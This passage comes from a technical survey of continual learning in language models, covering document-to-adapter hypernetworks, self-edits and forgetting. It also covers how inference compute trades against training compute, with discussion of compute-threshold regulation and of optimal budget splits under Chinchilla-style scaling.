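|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 8.8 |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 |
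| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 |

The first row is only a reference, since nobody knows the user's question in advance. The times exclude training the hypernetwork, which is worthwhile only over many documents. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation with hundreds or thousands of questions would outperform their method but take much longer.

Doc-to-LoRA can store an exact detail. After training on texts of at most 256 tokens, it recalled a four-digit number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the language model's context window. TTT-E2E failed a similar test, but it had not been trained on the task, whereas Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork had. Answering a question about a 128,000-token text took less than 50 MB of extra memory with the adapter, compared with more than 12 GB with the text in the prompt.

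Two earlier methods produce adapters from other inputs. Text-to-LoRA starts from a plain-language description of a task and needs no gradient steps for a new one (*PRISP*, 2026). Charakorn and colleagues found that it did not store the contents of documents well, as one would expect given its narrower training data.

Muhtar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *StreamAdapter*, convert examples that would otherwise stay in the prompt. Their method compresses the attention layers' stored keys and values into a fixed-size state h, then changes each selected weight matrix W to

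$$W'=W+W_1h^{\top}W_2$$

where training has fixed the thin matrices W₁ and W₂. They report results as good as or better than ordinary in-context learning with far fewer examples in the prompt. The time to generate each token stays constant however many examples the system has absorbed, but so does the size of h, so more examples must share the same space.

Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, scaled the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, up from at most 14 billion in previous targets. Most of their hypernetwork is independent of the target model, so they trained it on small models, which took less compute, before moving it to the large one. They tested the adapted and original models on unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, with neither model seeing the document. The adapted model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% for the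 original, or about 59% fewer errors. But the test gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step, so it does not measure how well the model would answer questions about a document.

### Learning to write training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, which still updates the model by gradient descent but trains it to write the data for that update. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. Fine-tuning on that text produces an adapter, and the adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the researchers sample five self-edits for each of 50 passages, keep the one for each passage that led to the best answers, and train the model to write more like those.

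The value of a self-edit depends on the current weights, because training on a fact they already encode is not useful. Zweiger and colleagues therefore scored new self-edits each round instead of reusing old scores. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on 974 questions.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
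| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, which agrees with the findings of Lampinen and colleagues on spelling out a document's consequences. With 200 passages, rewriting them to spell out their consequences accounts for 8.8 points of the gain, and learning to rewrite them better adds 2.8. On single passages, training on SEAL's data beats training on GPT-4.1's by only 0.7 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

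In a second experiment, SEAL learned to choose the settings for training on ARC puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before outer-loop training. The test covered 40 attempts on eight puzzles, all chosen because a small model could solve them with the right settings.

Scoring one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because each required fine-tuning and testing a model. One round needed 750 such runs, which took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. Scoring also required questions and answers for every passage, which most documents lack.

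*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly as any executable procedure a system uses to change itself. This could include gathering data or rewriting the software around the model, but both this work and SEAL restrict self-edits to training data and settings.

### Forgetting and interference

New updates can damage what earlier ones stored. For example, a memory with two weights, both starting at zero, might need to return 1 for the key (1, 0) and −1 for the key (0.6, 0.8). Fully correcting the first answer sets the weights to (1, 0), and fully correcting the second then changes them to (0.04, −1.28). The second answer is now right, but the memory returns 0.04 for the first key instead of 1.

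The memory can store both facts, since the weights (1, −2) answer both correctly. It lost the first fact because the second correction used only the second fact. If training returns to each key in turn, the error on the first falls from 0.96 to 0.35 after a second pass and to about 0.02 after a fifth. This is the idea behind replay, which mixes old examples with new ones.

Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a sequence of eight passages, updating the weights after each and retesting all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. They also suggest that interference between gradients explains why SEAL scored lower on 200 passages together (43.8%) than on single passages (47.0%). The two settings used different amounts of synthetic text, so interference may not account for the whole difference. Saka found much larger damage to a different ability,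 mathematics, after writing 30 facts in sequence.

AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, improved smoothly over 4.9 million games, and Silver and colleagues saw no catastrophic forgetting. Self-play may help prevent forgetting by continually producing positions that exercise old skills. The best version of the Hex system kept all its earlier data, and STaR restarted from the original weights in every round. A model that learns from a stream of users' documents may be unable to do either, because old data may be private or retraining on it may take too much compute.

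Separate adapters avoid the problem by giving each document its own weights, so adding or removing one document's weights leaves the rest unchanged. The system then has to choose the right adapter for each question. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that Doc-to-LoRA makes the model treat every question as if it were about the stored document. If so, leaving an adapter on all the time would cause problems with unrelated questions.

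### More than two timescales

These adapters fall between the two loops. They last longer than a context, but each applies to only one document and leaves the shared weights unchanged. External notes also fall in between. The survey by Chen and colleagues orders adaptation by how long it lasts: revised answers disappear with the episode, test-time updates last for a session, and changes to an agent's notes, skills and surrounding software can accumulate indefinitely.

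Periodic consolidation would connect an agent's context, files, and weights. The agent might keep today's work in its context, write useful findings to a file, and train on the file each week. Zweiger and colleagues propose a similar process, in which an agent writes a self-edit after an interaction and uses it to update its weights. More frequent updates make new knowledge available sooner but leave less time to find errors before they enter the weights.

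*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, builds several timescales into one network. It describes a model and its training as a set of nested optimisation problems, each with its own information flow and update frequency. Its continuum memory system is a chain of MLP blocks that update at different intervals. If three blocks updated every thousand, every hundred thousand and every ten million tokens, a stream of ten million tokens would update them 10,000, 100 and 1 times respectively. The fastest block could adapt to the current document while the slowest retained patterns that recur across many documents.

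In this picture, a conventional language model is the special case that uses the two extremes, with activations that change at every token and weights that never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues also built an architecture called Hope on these principles and reported that it modelled language better than standard transformers. This result supports Hope as a language model but doesn't show that such a system can keep learning for months after release.

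### Are long contexts and notes enough?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system that learns during use needs lasting weight updates. Mohsen Arjmandi's game-playing agent *Sensi* relies on saved notes alone. He argues that the agent's bottleneck has shifted from learning efficiency to perception, which should be easier to fix.

The evidence for that position is mixed. The first version of Sensi recorded 15 correct facts about a game and solved two levels. On the third, it stopped revising its notes and repeated single actions for more than 100 turns. The second version worked through a list of things to learn in about 32 actions, where other systems reportedly needed 1,600 to 3,000 to model a game, but it solved no levels. The part that compared successive screens made mistakes, the agent recorded them as facts, and a second model approved them because they were consistent with one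 another. The efficiency comparison therefore means little, because the agent completed its list without learning how the game worked.

Charakorn and colleagues (2026) argue instead that frequent knowledge updates should go into the weights, because prompts are temporary and use a lot of memory, and models often do worse as their contexts grow. Their results show much lower memory use but usually lower accuracy. On a long-document test that required combining facts, Doc-to-LoRA reached 85.7% of the score the model achieved with the text in its prompt.

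Devine and colleagues (2026) expect that combining the adapter in the weights with the document in the prompt will matter most. Charakorn and colleagues found that this gave small gains on two sets of long documents, but none on the short passages. Devine and colleagues have not yet measured the effect on real tasks with their larger model.

Whether to keep an adaptation in notes or in weights probably depends on what the system has to learn. Notes suit facts and procedures that the model already knows how to use, and a person can correct a false note. They are less promising when the model lacks the underlying skill. Genewein and colleagues' networks, for example, could not match the two-coin predictor with any prefix, but could with fine-tuning. Efficiency also matters, since a model must process or store its notes for every use, while an adapter takes work to produce but little to use.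 None of these experiments followed a system through months of work, which would give false notes and interference between updates time to build up.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers usually test a model before they release it. If its weights keep changing after release, the test results describe an earlier version. A model that refused a dangerous request during testing may answer it after training on thousands of unrelated documents. If every user has a separate adapter, no single test covers them all. Repeating the tests after each update would help, but the time required could cancel the advantage of updates that take less than a second.

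Notes also change behaviour after testing, but as Chen and colleagues point out in their survey, people can inspect and edit the software and notes around a model. An adapter is a set of numbers, and its effects are much harder to predict.

Charakorn and colleagues suggest safety instructions as prime candidates for context distillation, because these instructions otherwise take up space in the prompt in every conversation. Distillation would save that space, but the model might follow the instructions less reliably than it did from the prompt, and later updates could make it less reliable still. A developer who moved safety instructions into the weights would need to test the distilled model itself and retest it after every later change.

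## How much inference compute replaces how much training compute

Consolidation uses more compute in training so that later queries need less. A developer can also do the reverse by training a weaker model and letting it compute for longer on each query. The exchange rate between training and inference compute is the factor by which inference compute per query must rise to keep performance constant when training compute falls by a factor of ten.

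To measure it, researchers train several models with different amounts of compute, run each at several inference budgets and record the scores. They then pick one score, find the budget at which each model reaches it, and join these points into a curve of equal performance. Let T be training compute, I inference compute per query and S the score. The slope of the curve on logarithmic scales is

$$e=-\frac{d\log I}{d\log T}=\frac{\partial S/\partial\log T}{\partial S/\partial\log I}$$

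and the exchange rate is 10ᵉ. Suppose tenfold more training adds 12 points to the score and tenfold more inference adds 10. Then e is 1.2, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 16 times as much inference.

These curves tend to be L-shaped. At one end, more inference compute no longer raises the weaker model's score, so it can't make up for the missing training. At the other end, the stronger model already answers in a single pass, so its inference compute can't be cut further. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the range between these limits at "often a few orders of magnitude".

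Replacing training compute with inference compute at a favourable rate may not reduce total compute, because the extra inference compute is needed for every query, as *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) therefore counts both training and inference compute when choosing a model's size.

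### Early measurements

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and used matches between 2,800 saved snapshots to give each one an Elo rating. The models trained with a search of 64 nodes per move, and Jones tested some of them with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed to reach a given Elo rating by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of a single-node search, so e is about 1.2.

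Jones had expected inference compute to be much less useful than the same amount of training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search at inference has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. The substitution also works unusually well in Hex because the program can simulate any line of play exactly and determine who wins.

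Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several techniques, mostly for language models and game-playing systems. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates, in orders of magnitude, of how far each technique can trade one kind of compute for the other.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
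| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning (removing weights that matter little) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 |

As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for using somewhat more than one additional order of magnitude of the other. They could not estimate a range for chain-of-thought reasoning.

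The row for cheap checking implies that a model could make up for a thousandfold cut in training with a million times more inference. Tasks of this kind include writing a program that must pass automatic tests, where a wrong attempt does no harm. The average rate over the whole range is 100 to 1, which is worse than the 28 to 1 for expensive checking. The main benefit of cheap checking is therefore that inference can replace more of the training.

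### A comparison at equal total compute

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a language model given extra inference compute could beat one about 14 times larger at the same total compute. The study tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition maths problems. Both models were trained on the same amount of data, and the larger one gave a single answer to each problem.

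With N weights, training takes about 6N FLOP per token and inference about 2N. A model M times larger multiplies both totals by M. If the small model puts the whole difference into inference, it can multiply its own inference compute by

$$M+\frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, divided by the number in its training data. Snell and colleagues tested three values of R. The last column of the table divides the small model's budget by the larger model's compute per answer.

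| R | Small model's budget, in single answers of its own | Budget relative to the larger model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 |

When few queries are expected, the compute saved on training allows a lot of inference on each one. At R = 22, the small model gets only about 13% more inference compute per query than the large one, so it would need an exchange rate close to 1 to outperform it. At Jones's rate for Hex, replacing 14 times as much training compute would take about 22 times as much inference compute, slightly more than the small model gets even with the fewest expected queries.

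The small model still did better in many cases, depending on the problem's difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy and medium problems, the small model with extra inference generally beat the larger model when R was below 1, and on easy problems it could also do so at higher loads. On hard problems or at high loads, the larger model usually did better. None of the search methods made much progress on the hardest fifth.

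The best way to use the inference budget also varied with difficulty. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. The baseline, best-of-N, samples N answers and keeps the one a verifier scores highest. Choosing the method by difficulty matched its performance with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256. This comparison leaves out the samples used to estimate difficulty, which far outnumbered those used to answer the problems.

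The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because a vote over several answers might have improved the larger model's score too. The result also depends on training the small model to revise its answers and on a specially trained verifier.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion weights, using a well-chosen search method, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. This result doesn't give an exchange rate between inference and training compute, because the models' developers also trained them differently. It does show that size alone is a poor guide to what a small model can do on math problems of this type.

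### Estimates for reasoning models

These studies predate most reasoning models or leave them out. The most direct recent estimate comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does not necessarily share its conclusions. The paper groups public results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it generated. It then averages the ten best scores in each group and estimates how many tokens models at each level of training compute need to score 70%. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 output tokens in total, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

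The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio of the two figures is 14.4, or about 1.16 orders. The corrected value is very close to Jones's for Hex, but this may be a coincidence, because Jones measured compute and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, and a larger model uses more compute per token. If developers had divided the tenfold increase in training compute equally between model size and data, the larger models would have about 3.2 times as many weights. The smaller models would then need only about 4.6 times as much inference compute as the larger ones.

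The estimate also compares models from different dates. A newer model may be better than an older one for reasons other than compute. Companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, so many of the training figures are themselves estimates. Ruiloba Portilla names the scarcity of data as the main limitation. One score on one benchmark, with no margin of error, supports only a rough rate of ten to one.

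OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released together, are a cleaner comparison. The larger took about nine times as much training compute, but their compute per token is fairly similar because the smaller uses 3.6 billion weights for each token and the larger uses 5.1 billion. The larger model scored higher at every budget. With extra tokens, its score also rose about five times as fast on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. When the larger model improves faster, the gap widens as both use more tokens, and the smaller one needs ever more inference to match the larger one's score.

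The rate also depends on which kind of training a developer cuts. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared the published curves for OpenAI's reasoning models. On AIME problems, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. o3, the next model, used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. By this estimate, about three times as much inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in reinforcement learning compute.

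In Ord's example, reinforcement learning was still a small part of training compute, so increasing it tenfold only raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. That 9% increase in training compute cut the inference compute for each query by two-thirds. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold again multiplies total training compute by 5.5 and still cuts inference compute by no more than two-thirds.

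Training and inference also complement each other. Ord's comparison of two Claude models suggests that reasoning training let the newer one productively use about 30 times as many tokens, and that this contributed more to the overall improvement than the gain at a fixed length did. Skipping that training would save compute but leave a model that could not use the extra inference.

A rise in tokens per task over time does not by itself show that developers are replacing training with inference. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* points out that models use more inference partly because people give them larger tasks, which would also take a person longer.

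### Why the rates differ

Suppose a large model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and something can check the answers perfectly. A smaller model that succeeds in 2% of attempts needs about 11 tries to have the same 20% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds in 0.02%, it needs about 1,100, and if it never succeeds, no number of attempts is enough. The same cut in training can therefore take a few extra attempts to offset, take many, or be impossible to offset, depending on how much it lowers the success rate. This is why Snell and colleagues' results depended so heavily on difficulty.

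The 11 tries help much less without a reliable check, and a learned verifier can even lower accuracy. When Snell and colleagues searched harder for solutions that their verifier scored highly, accuracy on easy problems fell, apparently because the search favored solutions that the verifier had scored too highly. Their revision model also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so they needed a vote or a verifier to choose among its successive answers. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a simple mathematical model, where drawing more candidate answers beats training on more data if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

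The calculation with 11 tries also assumes that failures are independent, but a model that misreads a question will often misread it the same way again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of repetition in tests at the UK AI Security Institute, where models could submit up to 999 answers to each task. On three of the benchmarks, between 92% and 100% of the unsuccessful runs ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer.

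Further attempts at a question can help more when the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. The first figure overstates the gain in ordinary use, because nobody can confirm the answer to an open question on demand.

Context length and time set further limits. A model's context window eventually fills up, so McFadyen and colleagues replaced earlier steps with a summary whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. A summary can leave out a detail that matters later. Separate attempts can run in parallel, but within one attempt, a model that writes 100 tokens per second takes 10 seconds to write 1,000 tokens and almost three hours to write a million.

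The exchange rate between inference and training compute depends on the inference method as well as the pair of models being compared. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared well-known methods on eight open models, generating more than 30 billion tokens, and found that no method was always best.

### From one benchmark to another

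McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. The table shows the average gains. The last column puts them on a common scale, which assumes that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
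| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose that tenfold more training compute would add ten points on each of these benchmarks. Matching that gain with extra inference would take about 7 times as many tokens on FrontierMath, 39 times as many on Humanity's Last Exam, and ten billion times as many on SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, no conceivable number of tokens would be enough. The true gains from training surely differ between benchmarks too, which is another reason not to apply one benchmark's rate to another.

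Individual models differ widely from these averages, which all come from one simple set-up, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. HealthBench scores may improve so little because the answers depend on medical knowledge that a model either has or lacks, or because the automatic grader cannot detect further improvement.

Newer models gained more from large inference budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. Extra inference may therefore let an older model match the score a newer one gets with a small budget, but not the score the newer one gets with a large budget.

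### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need closer scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. These laws treat training compute as a reasonable guide to what a model can do.

In the Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord argued that inference could "derail" this approach. In his later report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), he said more cautiously that inference complicates it. Ord (2025), *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. It would fall below both thresholds while matching a model well above them.

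The example uses inference to replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. That would take about 3,400 times as much inference at Jones's rate, or about 3,000 times as much at the rate implied by the GPQA figures. But nobody has shown that either rate holds over that range for language models. Villalobos and Atkinson's table includes a trade that large only for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it requires a millionfold increase in inference. Ord acknowledges that the performance of current methods often plateaus, after which no amount of additional inference improves it.

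A gap of one order of magnitude in training compute is much easier to close. By the GPQA estimate, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute would need about 14 times as many inference tokens to match one trained at the threshold. Few companies would use that many tokens to serve millions of customers, but someone with a few important tasks might, including a person seeking help with a weapon. Ord expects the risk to appear first in uses of this kind.

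Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful. In the public data, returns from inference diminish in every period, and models with more training score higher at any given budget. But the analysis leaves out repeated sampling with a filter, the method that lets inference compute replace training compute over the widest range. Cyberattacks are a worrying example because an attacker can often tell immediately whether an attempt has worked. All ten models tested on McFadyen and colleagues' set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt.

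A given amount of inference is becoming cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard group of benchmarks at a fixed level of performance falls by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly notes, in reply to Ord, that smaller models come to match earlier, larger ones.

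Inference can also produce training data, as in expert iteration. Ord notes that computation used this way counts towards the EU threshold, but the threshold's obligations apply only once a company places the model on the EU market. A company could therefore improve a model internally for some time before regulators or the public learned what it could do. Ruiloba Portilla considers this use of inference harder to dismiss than extra inference after release, though one cannot tell from the public data whether companies are using it successfully.

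Ord does not recommend abandoning the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still need large training runs. One option is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This would cover the model in his example but make the rules less clear-cut. Another option is to regulate by measured capability, which the EU's law allows but California's does not. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

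A capability test with too small an inference budget can miss a dangerous ability. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets. A regulator could then judge a model by its score at the budget a well-funded attacker could afford, which may be far more than an ordinary customer would pay.

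## How to divide a compute budget between training and inference

A developer trains a model once but runs it on every query. The exchange rates in the previous section compare training compute with the inference compute for one query, while a budget has to cover all the queries a model answers in its lifetime. With T for training compute, Q for the number of queries and i for the compute per query, the total is

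$$C=T+Qi$$

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and uses 10¹³ FLOP per query. After a trillion queries, inference has used as much compute as training. After 100 trillion, training accounts for about 1% of the total.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a larger training run improves every later answer, while extra inference improves only one answer but can be reserved for hard or valuable queries. The developer of a chatbot that handles billions of routine queries therefore has reason to put more compute into training, while a research group with a dozen important problems has reason to run inference longer on each.

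### A rule for the split

Epoch AI derived the split with the lowest total from the exchange rate. Assume that β orders of magnitude more training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute at the same performance, and write I for total inference, Qi. If T and I already give the lowest total for some level of performance, then moving a distance t along the curve of equal performance changes the total to

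$$C(t)=10^{-\beta t}\,T+10^{\alpha t}\,I$$

The minimum is at t = 0, so the derivative there is zero:

$$\ln 10\,(\alpha I-\beta T)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{T}{T+I}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Increasing training compute T by 1% adds 0.01T and saves about 0.01(α/β)I of inference compute. At the best split, these two amounts are equal. The ratio α/β is the slope e from the previous section. Counting all Q queries instead of one multiplies inference compute by Q but doesn't change the slope.

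In Epoch AI's example, α is 2 and β is 1, so ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 100. A company with 300 zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ FLOP) might give 150 to each. If it raised training by 0.1 orders of magnitude, to 188.8, it could cut inference by 0.2 orders of magnitude, to 94.6, and the total would fall to 283.5 with no change in performance. The formula gives two-thirds of the budget to training, which here means 200 for training and 100 for inference. From that split, the same shift would raise the total to 314.9, and a shift the other way would raise it too.

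Training's share of the compute budget changes slowly with the exchange rate, or slope, between training and inference compute. Jones's slope of 1.2 for Hex puts the share at 55%. The trades in Villalobos and Atkinson's table put it between 37%, for training a smaller model on more data, and 67%, for repeated sampling when answers are easy to check. One kind of compute would exceed the other tenfold only if the slope were above 10 or below 0.1.

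Higher demand raises the best amounts of training compute and total inference compute but leaves their shares of the budget unchanged. The best amount of training compute, T, grows in proportion to Q^{1/(1+e)}. When the slope e is 1, a hundredfold increase in queries calls for ten times as much training compute and a tenth as much compute per query. The company in the first example would then use 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹² per query, for a total of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of about 10²⁷.

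This assumes that the company knows the demand in advance. If it trained for 100 trillion queries and received only one trillion, it would use about five times as much compute as necessary. It also assumes that the exchange rate is constant, at least near the chosen split. Once a company has made every known substitution, inference may still dominate its budget, with no known way to reduce it.

The derivation also assumes a FLOP costs the same in both uses. In practice, the speed at which chips can fetch data from memory often limits inference, and compute bought later tends to be cheaper. Repeating the derivation with T and I in dollars gives the same formula, so if the slope is constant, α/(α+β) is the share of spending. If inference becomes cheaper, the company should buy more of it but keep the shares of spending the same.

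In a related argument, Epoch AI assumes that running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much work. Output is then proportional to I·Tᶜ, where c is the same slope. For a fixed amount of total compute, output is highest when training gets a share of c/(1+c), which is again α/(α+β). With c = 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, because there are twice as many copies and each does twice as much with the same compute. This can't continue forever, because every task has a level of training beyond which a model stops improving.

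### Chinchilla and the compute for serving

A developer also has to divide the training compute itself between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla, fitted the loss with the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters (weights), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute C, a larger model sees fewer tokens. At the best combination, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would reduce the loss equally, which gives

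$$N^{*}\propto C^{\,b/(a+b)},\qquad D^{*}\propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}$$

The fitted exponents for model size and training data were about equal, so both grow as the square root of compute. With a hundred times more compute, the best model is ten times larger and trained on ten times as much data. Developers often summarise the result as 20 training tokens per parameter. Under earlier scaling laws, the best model for a given compute budget was larger and trained on less data.

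Chinchilla scaling ignores what happens after training. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana and colleagues (2023) included the compute for serving. If users will process D_served tokens over the model's life, the problem becomes

$$\min_{N,D}\ 6ND+2N\,D_{\text{served}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(N,D)=L_{\text{target}}$$

Inference compute grows with the size of the model but not with the amount of training data. Heavy use therefore favours overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than would minimise the loss for the same training compute.

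The table is an illustration with both exponents set to one-third. Every model in it reaches the same loss as a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | FLOP per token served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.5 trillion | 99 | 7.3 × 10²³ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
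| 17.5 billion | 20 trillion | 1,139 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 8.75 billion | No amount is enough | – | – | – |

Halving the model once takes 23% more training compute, which the savings at inference offset after about 2 trillion served tokens. Halving it again takes more training compute still, which the savings offset only after about 39 trillion tokens. At 100 billion tokens a day, a figure Sam Altman once gave for OpenAI, this would take 20 days for the first halving and 13 months for the second.

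Released models have gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 2 7B trained on about 290, Gemma 7B on 857 and Gemma 2 9B on 889. These are 14 to 44 times the rule of thumb. (*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* mistakenly gives the ratios themselves as multiples of the recommended amount.)

### Training a model for repeated sampling

Sardana and colleagues' correction assumes a single pass through the model for each query. Roberts and colleagues, who wrote *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what to train if each query gets several attempts. A smaller model is less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but the same inference compute pays for more of them. Their Train-to-Test objective chooses the model size, the training data and the number of samples k together:

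$$\min_{N,D,k}L(N,D,k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 6ND\le C_{\text{train}},\quad 2Nk\le C_{\text{inf}}$$

C_inf is the inference compute for each token of the answer, summed over the samples. A model with N parameters that uses the whole budget gets k = C_inf/(2N) samples. With a budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP, a model with 37 million parameters gets about 27 samples and one with 901 million gets about one.

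The team modelled performance in two ways. The first adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D,k)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+\frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

The loss is the average of −log pass@k on a task, and G and γ are fitted constants. Substituting k = C_inf/2N turns the last term into G(2N/C_inf)^γ. Increasing the model size N raises this term but lowers another part of the loss.

The second approach predicts pass@k directly. Pass@k depends on both the average success rate and how that rate varies across questions. Suppose a model answers correctly in 10% of attempts on average. If every question is equally hard for it, 27 samples per question will solve 94% of the questions. If the success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which has the same average, 27 samples will solve 75%. With parameters 0.1 and 0.9, which put most questions near 0% and a few near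 100%, 27 samples will solve about 33%.

Roberts and colleagues therefore gave the success rates a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration ν. A higher ν means that the questions are more alike in difficulty. Both numbers depend on the Chinchilla loss, μ through an S-shaped curve and ν through an exponential one. The prediction is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\mathrm{B}\big(\mu\nu,\,(1-\mu)\nu+k\big)}{\mathrm{B}\big(\mu\nu,\,(1-\mu)\nu\big)}$$

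where B is the beta function, a standard integral.

The researchers fitted both approaches to 106 models trained at 12 levels of compute. The models had 5 million to 901 million parameters and were trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Eighty-five of the models came from an existing set built to study Chinchilla scaling. The researchers trained the other 21 because the existing models did not extend into the heavily overtrained region where the formulas put the optimum.

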